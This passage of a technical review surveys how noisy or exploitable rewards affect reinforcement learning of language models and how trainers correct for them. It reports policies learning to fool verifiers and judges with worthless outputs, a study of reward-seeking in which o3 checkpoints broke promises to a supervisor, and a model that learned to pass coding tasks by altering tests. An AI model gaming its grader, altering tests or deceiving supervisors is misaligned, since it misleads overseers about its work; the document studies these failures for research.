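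These results probably differ from those with planted errors because of what the policy could learn from each error. The word "python" works on every arithmetic problem, so every undeserved reward strengthens the same habit. A gap in the MBPP tests affects only one problem, and a wrong program that passes there is of little use on others. For the most common persistent gap, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of judges as rewards, also found that an exploit tied to one answer stays within the training set, while one tied to a form of answer spreads beyond it.

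The designs also differ. Egashira and colleagues controlled the errors exactly and used a task with at least 65 points of possible improvement, so damage was easy to see. Zhang used errors that exist in practice, but in a setting where training on even the better reward improved the model little. His study is better evidence of what errors ordinary test suites contain than of how much those errors can harm a larger model in a longer run.

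### Accurate verifiers that fail in training

Model-based verifiers are more likely than test suites to have weaknesses that a model can exploit on every prompt. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared model-based and rule-based verifiers in mathematics. When the rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated.

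A small language model rechecked every answer that the rules rejected, to recover the correct ones. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO, its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the recheck added. Training with the recheck took about a quarter longer.

The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it did worse when used to train the policy, whose accuracy peaked at 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward jumped while its score from GPT-4o, which served as the oracle, fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce worthless outputs that the verifier accepted, and its accuracy eventually collapsed.

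A discriminative verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was more reliable. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. Huang and colleagues also tested many verifiers on 13 kinds of worthless answer. Verifiers that write text before their verdict accepted some kinds up to 77.9% of the time, while the discriminative ones almost never accepted any. Larger models usually accepted fewer of these answers, but not always.

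These tests didn't predict what would happen in training. The small model failed many of them even before fine-tuning, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × false positive rate for the pattern

A pattern's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the policy would collect from it per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge wrongly rewards 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 1% and is wrongly rewarded 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

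Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven judges in 36 runs. The policy began to exploit the judge in 12 of them. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. They also retested the two versions of Huang and colleagues' small model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate, fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one, as their exposures predicted.

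All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. The experiment exaggerates how often policies write such patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its fine-tuning data.

The outcome of training also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed with 5 of 10 random seeds, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

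The verifiers in Huang and colleagues' study could compare each answer with a reference. Without a reference, a judge can only assess whether an answer looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of arithmetic answers, in a setup that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also convinced judges from other model families, and a panel of three judges that all had to agree accepted 55% of them.

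### When the reference judge is fooled too

Open-ended requests may have no right answer to check, so researchers often use a stronger judge as the oracle. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, which scored existing responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Each judge supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

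The table compares five judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, measured on responses written before the policies were trained.

| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | rose, then fell |
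| 4B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 0.859 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 0.893 | rose to a high level |

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got training scores close to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. A judge's agreement on a fixed set of responses was again a poor guide to how well the trained policies would do. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but the reference judge gave the policies trained with it far higher scores than those trained with the 14B judges.

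Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. They found that the policy got its high scores by consistently using a strategy that misled the judge, not by answering well. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, but this did not stop the problem. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the policy ranked above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing.

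The smaller judges may have copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. An output that exploited those weaknesses would then score well with both, and the two scores would rise together. A rising score from a second judge is therefore not enough to show that a policy is improving, particularly if the judges are related, so someone also has to read the outputs.

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning, but they tested it on different tasks. Huang and colleagues, who found that verifiers without reasoning were safer, gave their verifiers a reference answer, so the verifiers only had to decide whether two answers matched. Liu and colleagues' judges had to assess quality without one. Reasoning did not protect a judge from exploitation in either study.

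### Does the policy learn to please its grader?

A policy can exploit a verifier without any notion of being graded. The arithmetic model that wrote "Certainly" only needed to write the word by chance and earn a reward for it. A more capable model might form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

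The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows whose preference the model follows.

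They applied this test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

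Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
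| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The main effect was that believing the grader rewards honesty made the model much more honest.

Training on exploitable rewards also strengthened reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, this model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 15 and 2 points.

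These results are good evidence that beliefs about a grader can change a model's behavior, and that this effect grew during one training run. They don't show why those beliefs have this effect. The model might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to some other goal, and the definition of reward-seeking covers both. The trend comes from a single run and mostly short coding tasks, and it was weaker in some of those tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

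The study also does not show that errors in the reward caused the trend, since predicting what the grader will reward would earn high scores even from a perfect grader. With a flawed grader, a reward-seeking model could work out what is likely to be accepted and try it deliberately, so a pattern that was rare at the start of training would no longer be safe to ignore.

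## How can a trainer reduce the noise or correct for it?

If a judge gives the same page a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next, the trainer can call it several times and average the scores. But each extra call uses time and money that could go toward generating and scoring another page, so the best number of calls depends on how much time and money each step takes.

### How many judge calls per output?

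Suppose the trainer samples *n* outputs and calls the judge *K* times on each. Let *V* be the variance that one output brings to the gradient estimate because the policy samples it at random, and *N* the variance that one judge call adds. If the judge's errors are independent, the gradient estimate has the variance

(*V* + *N*/*K*)/*n*

If an output costs *g* to generate and a judge call costs *j*, the whole batch costs *n*(*g* + *Kj*). A fixed budget allows a number of outputs proportional to 1/(*g* + *Kj*), so the variance is proportional to

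(*V* + *N*/*K*)(*g* + *Kj*) = *Vg* + *Nj* + *VjK* + *Ng*/*K*

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. Their sum is smallest when *Vj* = *Ng*/*K*², which gives

*K* = √(*Ng*/(*Vj*))

In the two-page example with a baseline of 0.25, *V* and *N* were equal when a coin toss moved each score by 0.5. The table shows the relative variance in that case for the same budget. Figures can be compared only within a column.

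| Calls per output | Generation costs 9 judge calls | Generation costs 1 judge call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 16.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 20 | 11.1 |

When generation is expensive, three judge calls per output are best and cut the variance by a fifth compared with one call, while nine are no better than one. When generation and judging cost the same, the trainer should call the judge once per output and spend the rest of the budget on more outputs, because a new output averages out both kinds of variance. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, point out that a judge call often costs more than sampling the response. In that case, a second call is worthwhile only if *N* is more than twice *V*.

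Averaging repeated calls to one judge can't remove errors that the judge makes every time. If a judge returns the same result on every repeated call, *N* = 0 and the formula gives a single call, however wrong the judge is. Using several different judges can average out errors peculiar to one of them, but not the errors they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined votes of nine leading judges were only about as informative as two independent votes.

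### When the judge's noise becomes the whole signal

The budget formula assumes that the update is proportional to the score, but GRPO breaks this assumption by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the outputs' true scores in a group, and let σ be the standard deviation of the judge's random error. In a large group, GRPO divides by √(*s*² + σ²). The table compares two groups that a judge scores with σ = 0.5 on a ten-point scale.

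| Group | Part of the advantage | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that differ (*s* = 2) | real differences | 2 | 0.97 |
| | judge's error | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Nearly equal pages (*s* = 0.1) | real differences | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| | judge's error | 0.5 | 0.98 |

Each figure is a standard deviation. When a prompt's pages are nearly equal, GRPO turns an error of half a point into advantages of about one, as large as the advantages for pages that really differ. The prompts the model can learn least from therefore add the most noise to the batch. Under Dr. GRPO, the error is the same size whether the pages are nearly equal or really differ.

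Extra judge calls don't help GRPO much here. With 16 calls per page, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but the divisor shrinks too, so error still makes up 61% of the variance of the advantages. Reducing that share to half takes 25 calls. It works better to use a divisor that doesn't depend on one group, such as the standard deviation of the whole batch, or not to divide at all.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a similar problem with human votes. They trained models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit threads where several people had answered the same request. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards each title in the model's list that the person named. On the film data, this random pick accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages.

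The trainer already has everyone's answers, so it can average the reward over all of them without collecting more scores. If the divisor is fixed, averaging leaves the expected update unchanged and can only reduce its variance. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which varies. With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the rescaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Averaged votes are fractions, and their standard deviation can be far smaller, so the rescaling can vary much more.

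Suppose 40 people answered a request, and only one of the model's eight lists contains a film that any of them named, and just one person named it. That list gets a reward of 1/40 and the others get 0. GRPO gives the list an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the film. A pass-or-fail judge can cause the same problem. If the trainer calls the judge 16 times on each of eight wrong outputs and averages the verdicts, a single mistaken pass gives one output a reward of 1/16 and an advantage of 2.65. With a majority vote, all eight outputs would get a reward of 0.

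In one run, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on averaged votes with GRPO's rescaling went badly wrong, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. After Li and colleagues added a control on list length, a Qwen model trained normally on the same kind of reward. They describe the amplification as a worst case.

ReMaRk keeps the rewards at 0 or 1 by rewarding any film that at least one person named. In its developers' tests on ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step result in 25 to 53% as many steps. With enough training, the two methods usually ended close together, as one would expect if the noise mainly slowed learning. Pooling the answers introduces systematic errors of its own, because a film that one person named counts as much as one that everybody named, and a good film that nobody named still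 earns nothing.

### Splitting a score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues measured how much a judge's randomness disturbs comparisons within a group. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored every response 16 times from 1 to 10. They compared the 16 rankings of each group with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 they suggest for stable training. Even small errors can lower *W* by reordering responses of similar quality, but some errors were large. The standard deviation of the scores for one response reached about 4.5, which on this scale means roughly half the scores were 1 and half were 10.

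Their remedy, ODRPO, replaces each score with a series of pass-or-fail rewards, one for each threshold. A score of 7 passes the thresholds from 1 to 7 and fails those from 8 to 10. The trainer computes a GRPO advantage for each threshold separately and adds them up:

*A*ᵢ = Σₖ (*r*ᵢₖ − mean of threshold *k*)/(standard deviation of threshold *k*)

Here *r*ᵢₖ is 1 if output *i* scores at least *k*. A threshold that all outputs pass, or all fail, contributes nothing. The full method also gives more weight to high thresholds and to those that about half the group passes, then rescales across the batch.

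Suppose four pages deserve scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, but the judge mistakenly gives the weakest page a 1. The table shows the advantages without the extra weights or the batch rescaling.

| Deserved score | GRPO, no mistake | GRPO, mistake | Thresholds, no mistake | Thresholds, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.41 | −1.71 | −2.31 | −10.97 |
| 7 (both pages) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 0.81 | 2.31 | 5.20 |

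Under GRPO, the mistake shrinks the gap between a 7 and the 8 from 1.41 to 0.36. With thresholds, the gap stays at 2.31 because only the threshold at 8 separates those pages, but the misjudged page's own penalty grows almost fivefold. The method also doesn't help when scores are nearly equal. If the scores are 7, 7, 7 and 8, only one threshold separates them, so the last page gets the same advantage as under GRPO, whether or not it deserved the extra point. Thresholds also leave fixed errors unchanged.

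The measured gains are modest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, thresholds raised GRPO's average over three benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.1%. They raised the average for MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, from 44.5% to 46.0%. The largest relative gain, 14.8%, was on a test of factual grounding, where thresholds raised MaxRL's score from 14.2% to 16.3%, still below plain GRPO's 19.0%.

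Patel and colleagues also tried repeated judging, taking the most frequent of several scores. Increasing the number of judge calls from 1 to 16 raised MaxRL's win rate against the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, from 53.2% to 54.6%. With one call, the threshold version reached 57.2% and plain GRPO reached 56.9%, so the choice of divisor mattered more in this experiment than 15 extra calls. Taking the most frequent score instead of the average may have limited the benefit of the extra calls because, like a judge at temperature 0, it discards how likely the other scores were.

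### Averaging over outputs with a value model

PPO's value model can average scores without repeated calls to the scorer. It learns from the noisy scores of many outputs, so random errors partly cancel in its predictions. The setting λ determines how much of this benefit reaches the policy. For a token *d* places before the end, PPO's advantage formula multiplies an error in the final reward by λ*ᵈ*. Every token receives the full error at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.95 a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of it, and its advantage depends almost entirely on the value model.

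Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, try to make the value model harder for noise to mislead. Their value model compresses the text into a random vector *z* before predicting the reward, and trains on the loss

−log *q*(reward | *z*) + β × KL(*p*(*z* | text) ‖ standard normal)

The second term penalizes *z* for carrying information about the text, so the model has to keep what predicts the reward and is less able to memorize coincidences. VRPO also attaches the output layer of a frozen language model to the value model. It adds losses on uncertain tokens to try to keep the value model focused on the important words.

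In one experiment, the rewards came from comparing answers with an earlier model's majority answer, which was often wrong. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics, science and factual benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 14.4% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.7% | 36.6% |
| VRPO | 25.1% | 38.1% |

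VRPO did best with both models, but most of its lead over GRPO with the weaker model doesn't require a value model. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't use one, scored 9.2 points higher than GRPO on average across the seven benchmarks, and VRPO scored 1.4 points higher than Dr. GRPO. That 1.4-point lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where VRPO scored 23.3% and Dr. GRPO 13.3%. The differences on the other six benchmarks cancel out.

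The results are more striking on dialogue, where the reward model favored long replies. Policies trained with PPO and GRPO wrote longer and longer replies until their performance collapsed. They finished at 40.1% and 36.2% on the project's measures of dialogue quality, compared with 83.8% for VRPO, whose replies stayed the same length. Averaging alone can't explain this, because a value model can learn a preference for length as easily as any other pattern. The compression may have prevented that, but the evidence comes from a single dialogue dataset. Zhu and colleagues say that VRPO doesn't fix every kind of reward noise. If the value model does learn a judge's bias, it will pass that bias on to the policy.

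### Inverting known error rates

A trainer who knows how often a pass-or-fail verifier errs can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two such corrections. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward *r* with

(*r* − FPR)/*J*

where *J* is again one minus both error rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, *J* is 0.6, so an acceptance becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejection becomes −0.1/0.6 = −0.167. The averages come out as they should:

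- Right output: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1
- Wrong output: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0

The policy gradient is then unbiased, by the earlier result on errors that average zero for each output. But the correction also increases the variance of the reward. It multiplies the distance between the two rewards by 1/*J*, which multiplies the variance by 2.8 at *J* = 0.6 and by 25 at *J* = 0.2.

The forward correction doesn't try to recover the true reward. It weights the log-probability gradients so that the average update points in the right direction, and it needs only the false negative rate. A pair of weights with this property is FNR for an accepted output and FNR − 1 for a rejected one, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example:

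- Right output: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0
- Wrong output: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6

Wrong outputs get a penalty of *J* and right ones get nothing, whatever the false positive rate is, so the average update is *J* times the clean one. The forward version never divides by a small *J*, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that it remains more stable under heavy noise.

Neither correction has any effect in GRPO if the trainer applies it before normalization. Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight outputs. The raw rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so an accepted output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. After the backward correction, the mean is still 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.722, so the advantage is again 1.25/0.722 = 1.73. With constant error rates, any correction that maps the two reward values to two others shifts and rescales the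 rewards, and GRPO's normalization removes both changes.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after normalization for this reason. They estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. When false negatives depended on the format of the answer, models trained with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the forward correction improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

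### Corrections that survive normalization

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the backward correction and change the divisor. One version builds on Dr. GRPO and has no divisor, so the stretch by 1/*J* remains. The other divides by the square root of an estimate *Z* of the variance that the true rewards would have:

*Z* = variance of corrected rewards − [*m* × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − *m*) × FPR(1 − FPR)]/*J*²

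Here *m* is the group's mean corrected reward. In a large group with the error rates above and a true pass rate of 0.25, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.521. The noise accounts for 0.333 of it, and the remaining 0.1875 is the variance of perfect rewards (0.25 × 0.75). Small groups give poor estimates. For example, if the error rates are 0.3 and 0.4 and the verifier accepts one output in eight, *Z* is −0.75. The software then replaces it with a small positive number, which can make the update very large.

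El Mansouri and colleagues tested this with reward models whose scores they had converted to pass or fail. With Dr. GRPO, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K rose 6.7 points, from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other combinations of policy and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On programming problems, one model improved from 9.0% to 10.5% and another from 8.6% to 8.7%.

The gains with Dr. GRPO may not come from removing noise. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the uncorrected update points in the right direction on average but is shorter by the factor *J*. The correction multiplies the reward's part of the update by 1/*J*, or 1.7 for the reward model behind the largest gain. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. Another result supports this reading. When the researchers flipped rewards at random with rates of 0.1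 and 0.2, the Llama model reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% when it trained on perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction acts as regularization. A simpler explanation is that larger steps or a weaker penalty would have helped the clean run too. An uncorrected run with a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty would test this.

Their results with GRPO also contain an accidental measurement of how much training runs vary:

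| Method | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Corrected rewards, ordinary divisor | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Corrected rewards, divided by √*Z* | 79.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues argue that the methods in the first two rows produce identical advantages. If so, the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% has to come from chance or some other detail of the runs, although they read it as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. The 2.7 points that √*Z* gained over GRPO with the same reward model are a smaller difference and could have the same causes.

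The method also needs accurate error rates. To estimate them, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems with known answers and changed numbers in half of the answers to make them wrong. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, in which case the measured false positive rate is too low. A single pair of rates also can't describe a verifier that errs on some prompts and not on others. If a wrong reference makes *J* negative for one prompt, that prompt's update points in the wrong direction, and multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't fix that.

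Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, keep GRPO's advantages but multiply them by a weight that depends on how the group split. The errors that concern them are right answers reached by faulty reasoning and wrong answers after mostly sound reasoning. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that the verifier flips each reward with the same probability *f*. If it accepts a share *q* of the group, the estimated true share is *t* = (*q* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*), limited to the range from 0 to 1. The weight that brings the noisy advantages closest to the true ones, in average squared error, is

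*w* = (1 − 2*f*) √(*t*(1 − *t*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)))

| Accepted out of 8 | Weight at *f* = 0.10 | Weight at *f* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A group in which nearly all answers get the same reward receives a low weight, because a single error changes its advantages most. At a flip rate of *f* = 0.15, S-GRPO ignores a single acceptance in a group of eight, since flips alone would produce about one. These weights differ between groups, so unlike a constant correction, they change the direction of the batch's total update.

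S-GRPO averaged 2.2 to 2.5 points higher than Dr. GRPO across four mathematics benchmarks with three models. Only one of those comparisons used a Dr. GRPO run that Shen and colleagues trained themselves. When they flipped 20% of the rewards, S-GRPO kept improving but GRPO made no visible progress in 100 steps, which are too few to tell whether it was learning slowly or not at all.

The weights are least suitable for hard prompts with a reliable verifier. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 83% of the groups with mixed rewards contain exactly one right answer, and S-GRPO with *f* = 0.15 discards every such group. The weights also don't protect against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Once half the rollouts in a group contain the trigger, the rewards split evenly and the group gets the highest weight.

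### Learning only from rejections

Many checks, such as small test suites, are reliable only when they reject. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, a paper from November 2026, measured this for Qwen3-4B before training:

| Verifier and benchmark | Rejected outputs that were wrong | Accepted outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs rejected |
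|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Constraint checks, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model checking itself, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

On TACO, a set of hard programming problems, the false positive rate is only 12%, but most accepted programs are wrong because correct ones are rare. Xu and colleagues argue that using estimated error rates to correct the rewards is unreliable, because estimating the rates requires known answers and the false positive rate rises as the policy learns to satisfy the checks.

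Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of rejected outputs and never directly raises that of accepted ones. For a rejected output, let Δ be its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the original model. The loss is

(*c*/*G*) × (2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ))

where *c* of the *G* outputs passed and β is a constant. The push against a rejected output is proportional to 2/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). It starts at 1 and falls to 0.09 when βΔ reaches −3, so the policy stops suppressing outputs that it has already made unlikely. The factor *c*/*G* skips groups in which everything failed, because those groups don't show where the freed probability should go.

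At the start of training, NOPO's penalty for a rejected output equals the one that Dr. GRPO would give it, −*c*/*G*. NOPO is then Dr. GRPO without its rewards for accepted outputs. Leaving them out changes less than it seems. In a large group *c*/*G* is close to the acceptance rate *q*, and the average of ∇log π is zero, so

−*q* E[(1 − *r*) ∇log π] = *q* E[*r* ∇log π]

The right-hand side is an ordinary policy gradient on the verifier's reward, multiplied by *q*. It moves probability from the rejected outputs to all the accepted ones, including the wrong programs that passed. On average, the first NOPO update therefore favors false positives just as an ordinary policy gradient does. The methods differ in later updates, as the loss stops pushing down outputs that are already rare.

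The results suggest that NOPO mainly keeps the policy's outputs varied. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | 1 | 16 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is much better when the model has one attempt, but NOPO is better when it has many. NOPO's advantage with many attempts carried over to three other programming benchmarks, where the model trained on CodeContests with NOPO solved an average of 29.5% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for the model trained with GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

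NOPO can't correct for false negatives, because it treats every rejection as proof of a mistake. It would work poorly with a mathematics checker that rejects equivalent forms of the right answer. It also gets little training signal when the verifier rejects few wrong outputs. On OlympiadBench, where the model found only about a tenth of its own errors, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the 4-billion-parameter model, but the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with GRPO.

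### Repairing the verifier

None of these methods restores information missing from the reward. Zhu and Kang trained models on data in which half the reference answers were wrong, and compared several improved algorithms with GRPO. None gained more than 2% on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3% below GRPO with clean data. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such labels even with the true error rates, because the wrong references matched the model's own mistakes. Checking the references again was the only remedy that worked.

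Other systematic errors can also be easier to repair than to correct for. *TinyV* measured how often a rule-based checker rejected correct mathematics answers, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck the rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The recheck can't catch wrong answers that the rules accepted, and it may accept some that they rejected. For the MBPP programming problems with incomplete tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives that an audit predicted.

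False positives that the policy can learn to trigger are the hardest to repair, because a new trigger can replace the old one. In the study where a pass-or-fail judge led to collapse with 5 of 10 random seeds, the researchers collected the strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and false positives no longer caused any collapses. But a new search found strings that the repaired judges still accepted 8.75 to 31% of the time. Alternating with an oracle, as Egashira and colleagues did, works without knowing the triggers in advance, but it requires a verifier that the policy can't fool.

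## Can perturbing the weights replace the policy gradient?

Policy gradient methods don't need to differentiate the reward, but they do need to backpropagate through the model. Evolution strategies (ES) work without backpropagation. The trainer adds random noise to the weights instead of sampling random tokens, scores what each altered model writes, and moves the weights toward the noise that led to the most reward. Evolutionary search over prompts or programs, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged.

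### One update, step by step

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw *N* noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_N. Each contains one random number per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Form *N* perturbed models with weights θ + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the noise.
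3. Have each perturbed model answer the same prompts, and average its rewards into one score *R*ₙ.
4. Normalize the scores: *Z*ₙ = (*R*ₙ − mean)/(standard deviation).
5. Add a weighted average of the noise to the weights: θ ← θ + α × (1/*N*) Σ *Z*ₙεₙ.

Step 4 normalizes rewards as GRPO does, but across models instead of rollouts. Qiu and colleagues used 30 perturbed models, with σ = 0.001 and a learning rate α of 0.0005. To avoid storing 30 copies of the model, their software keeps the random seed for each noise vector, adds the noise to the weights layer by layer, and later regenerates the same noise to subtract it.

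The perturbed models use greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), so differences between their answers come from the weights and not from sampling.

### Why a step function has a slope here

In the two-page example, a greedy policy writes the good page whenever the logit θ is above 0. When the good page has a probability of 0.25, θ is −1.10, so the policy writes the bad page and gets a reward of 0. A small change in θ leaves the reward at 0.

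ES follow the gradient of a different quantity, the average reward over all possible perturbations:

*J*(θ) = E[*R*(θ + σε)]

In the example, this is the probability that the noise raises the logit above 0. It varies smoothly with θ, although each perturbed model's reward is still 0 or 1.

| Noise σ | Average reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.096 |

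With too little noise, almost no perturbed model crosses the threshold. With too much, the noise blurs the step and the slope falls again.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive the update for the general case. Let *x* = θ + σε be the perturbed weights and *q*(*x*) their probability density. Since *q* is a bell curve centered on θ, log *q*(*x*) is −|*x* − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to θ is (*x* − θ)/σ² = ε/σ. The log-derivative identity then gives

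∇*J* = E[*R*(*x*) ∇log *q*(*x*)] = (1/σ) E[*R*(θ + σε) ε]

This is the argument behind the policy gradient, applied to random weights instead of random tokens. Computing ∇log π(*y*) for a policy gradient requires backpropagation, but here the corresponding term is the noise itself, which the trainer already has. Step 5 omits the factor 1/σ because the learning rate can absorb it.

### Conflicting results on Countdown

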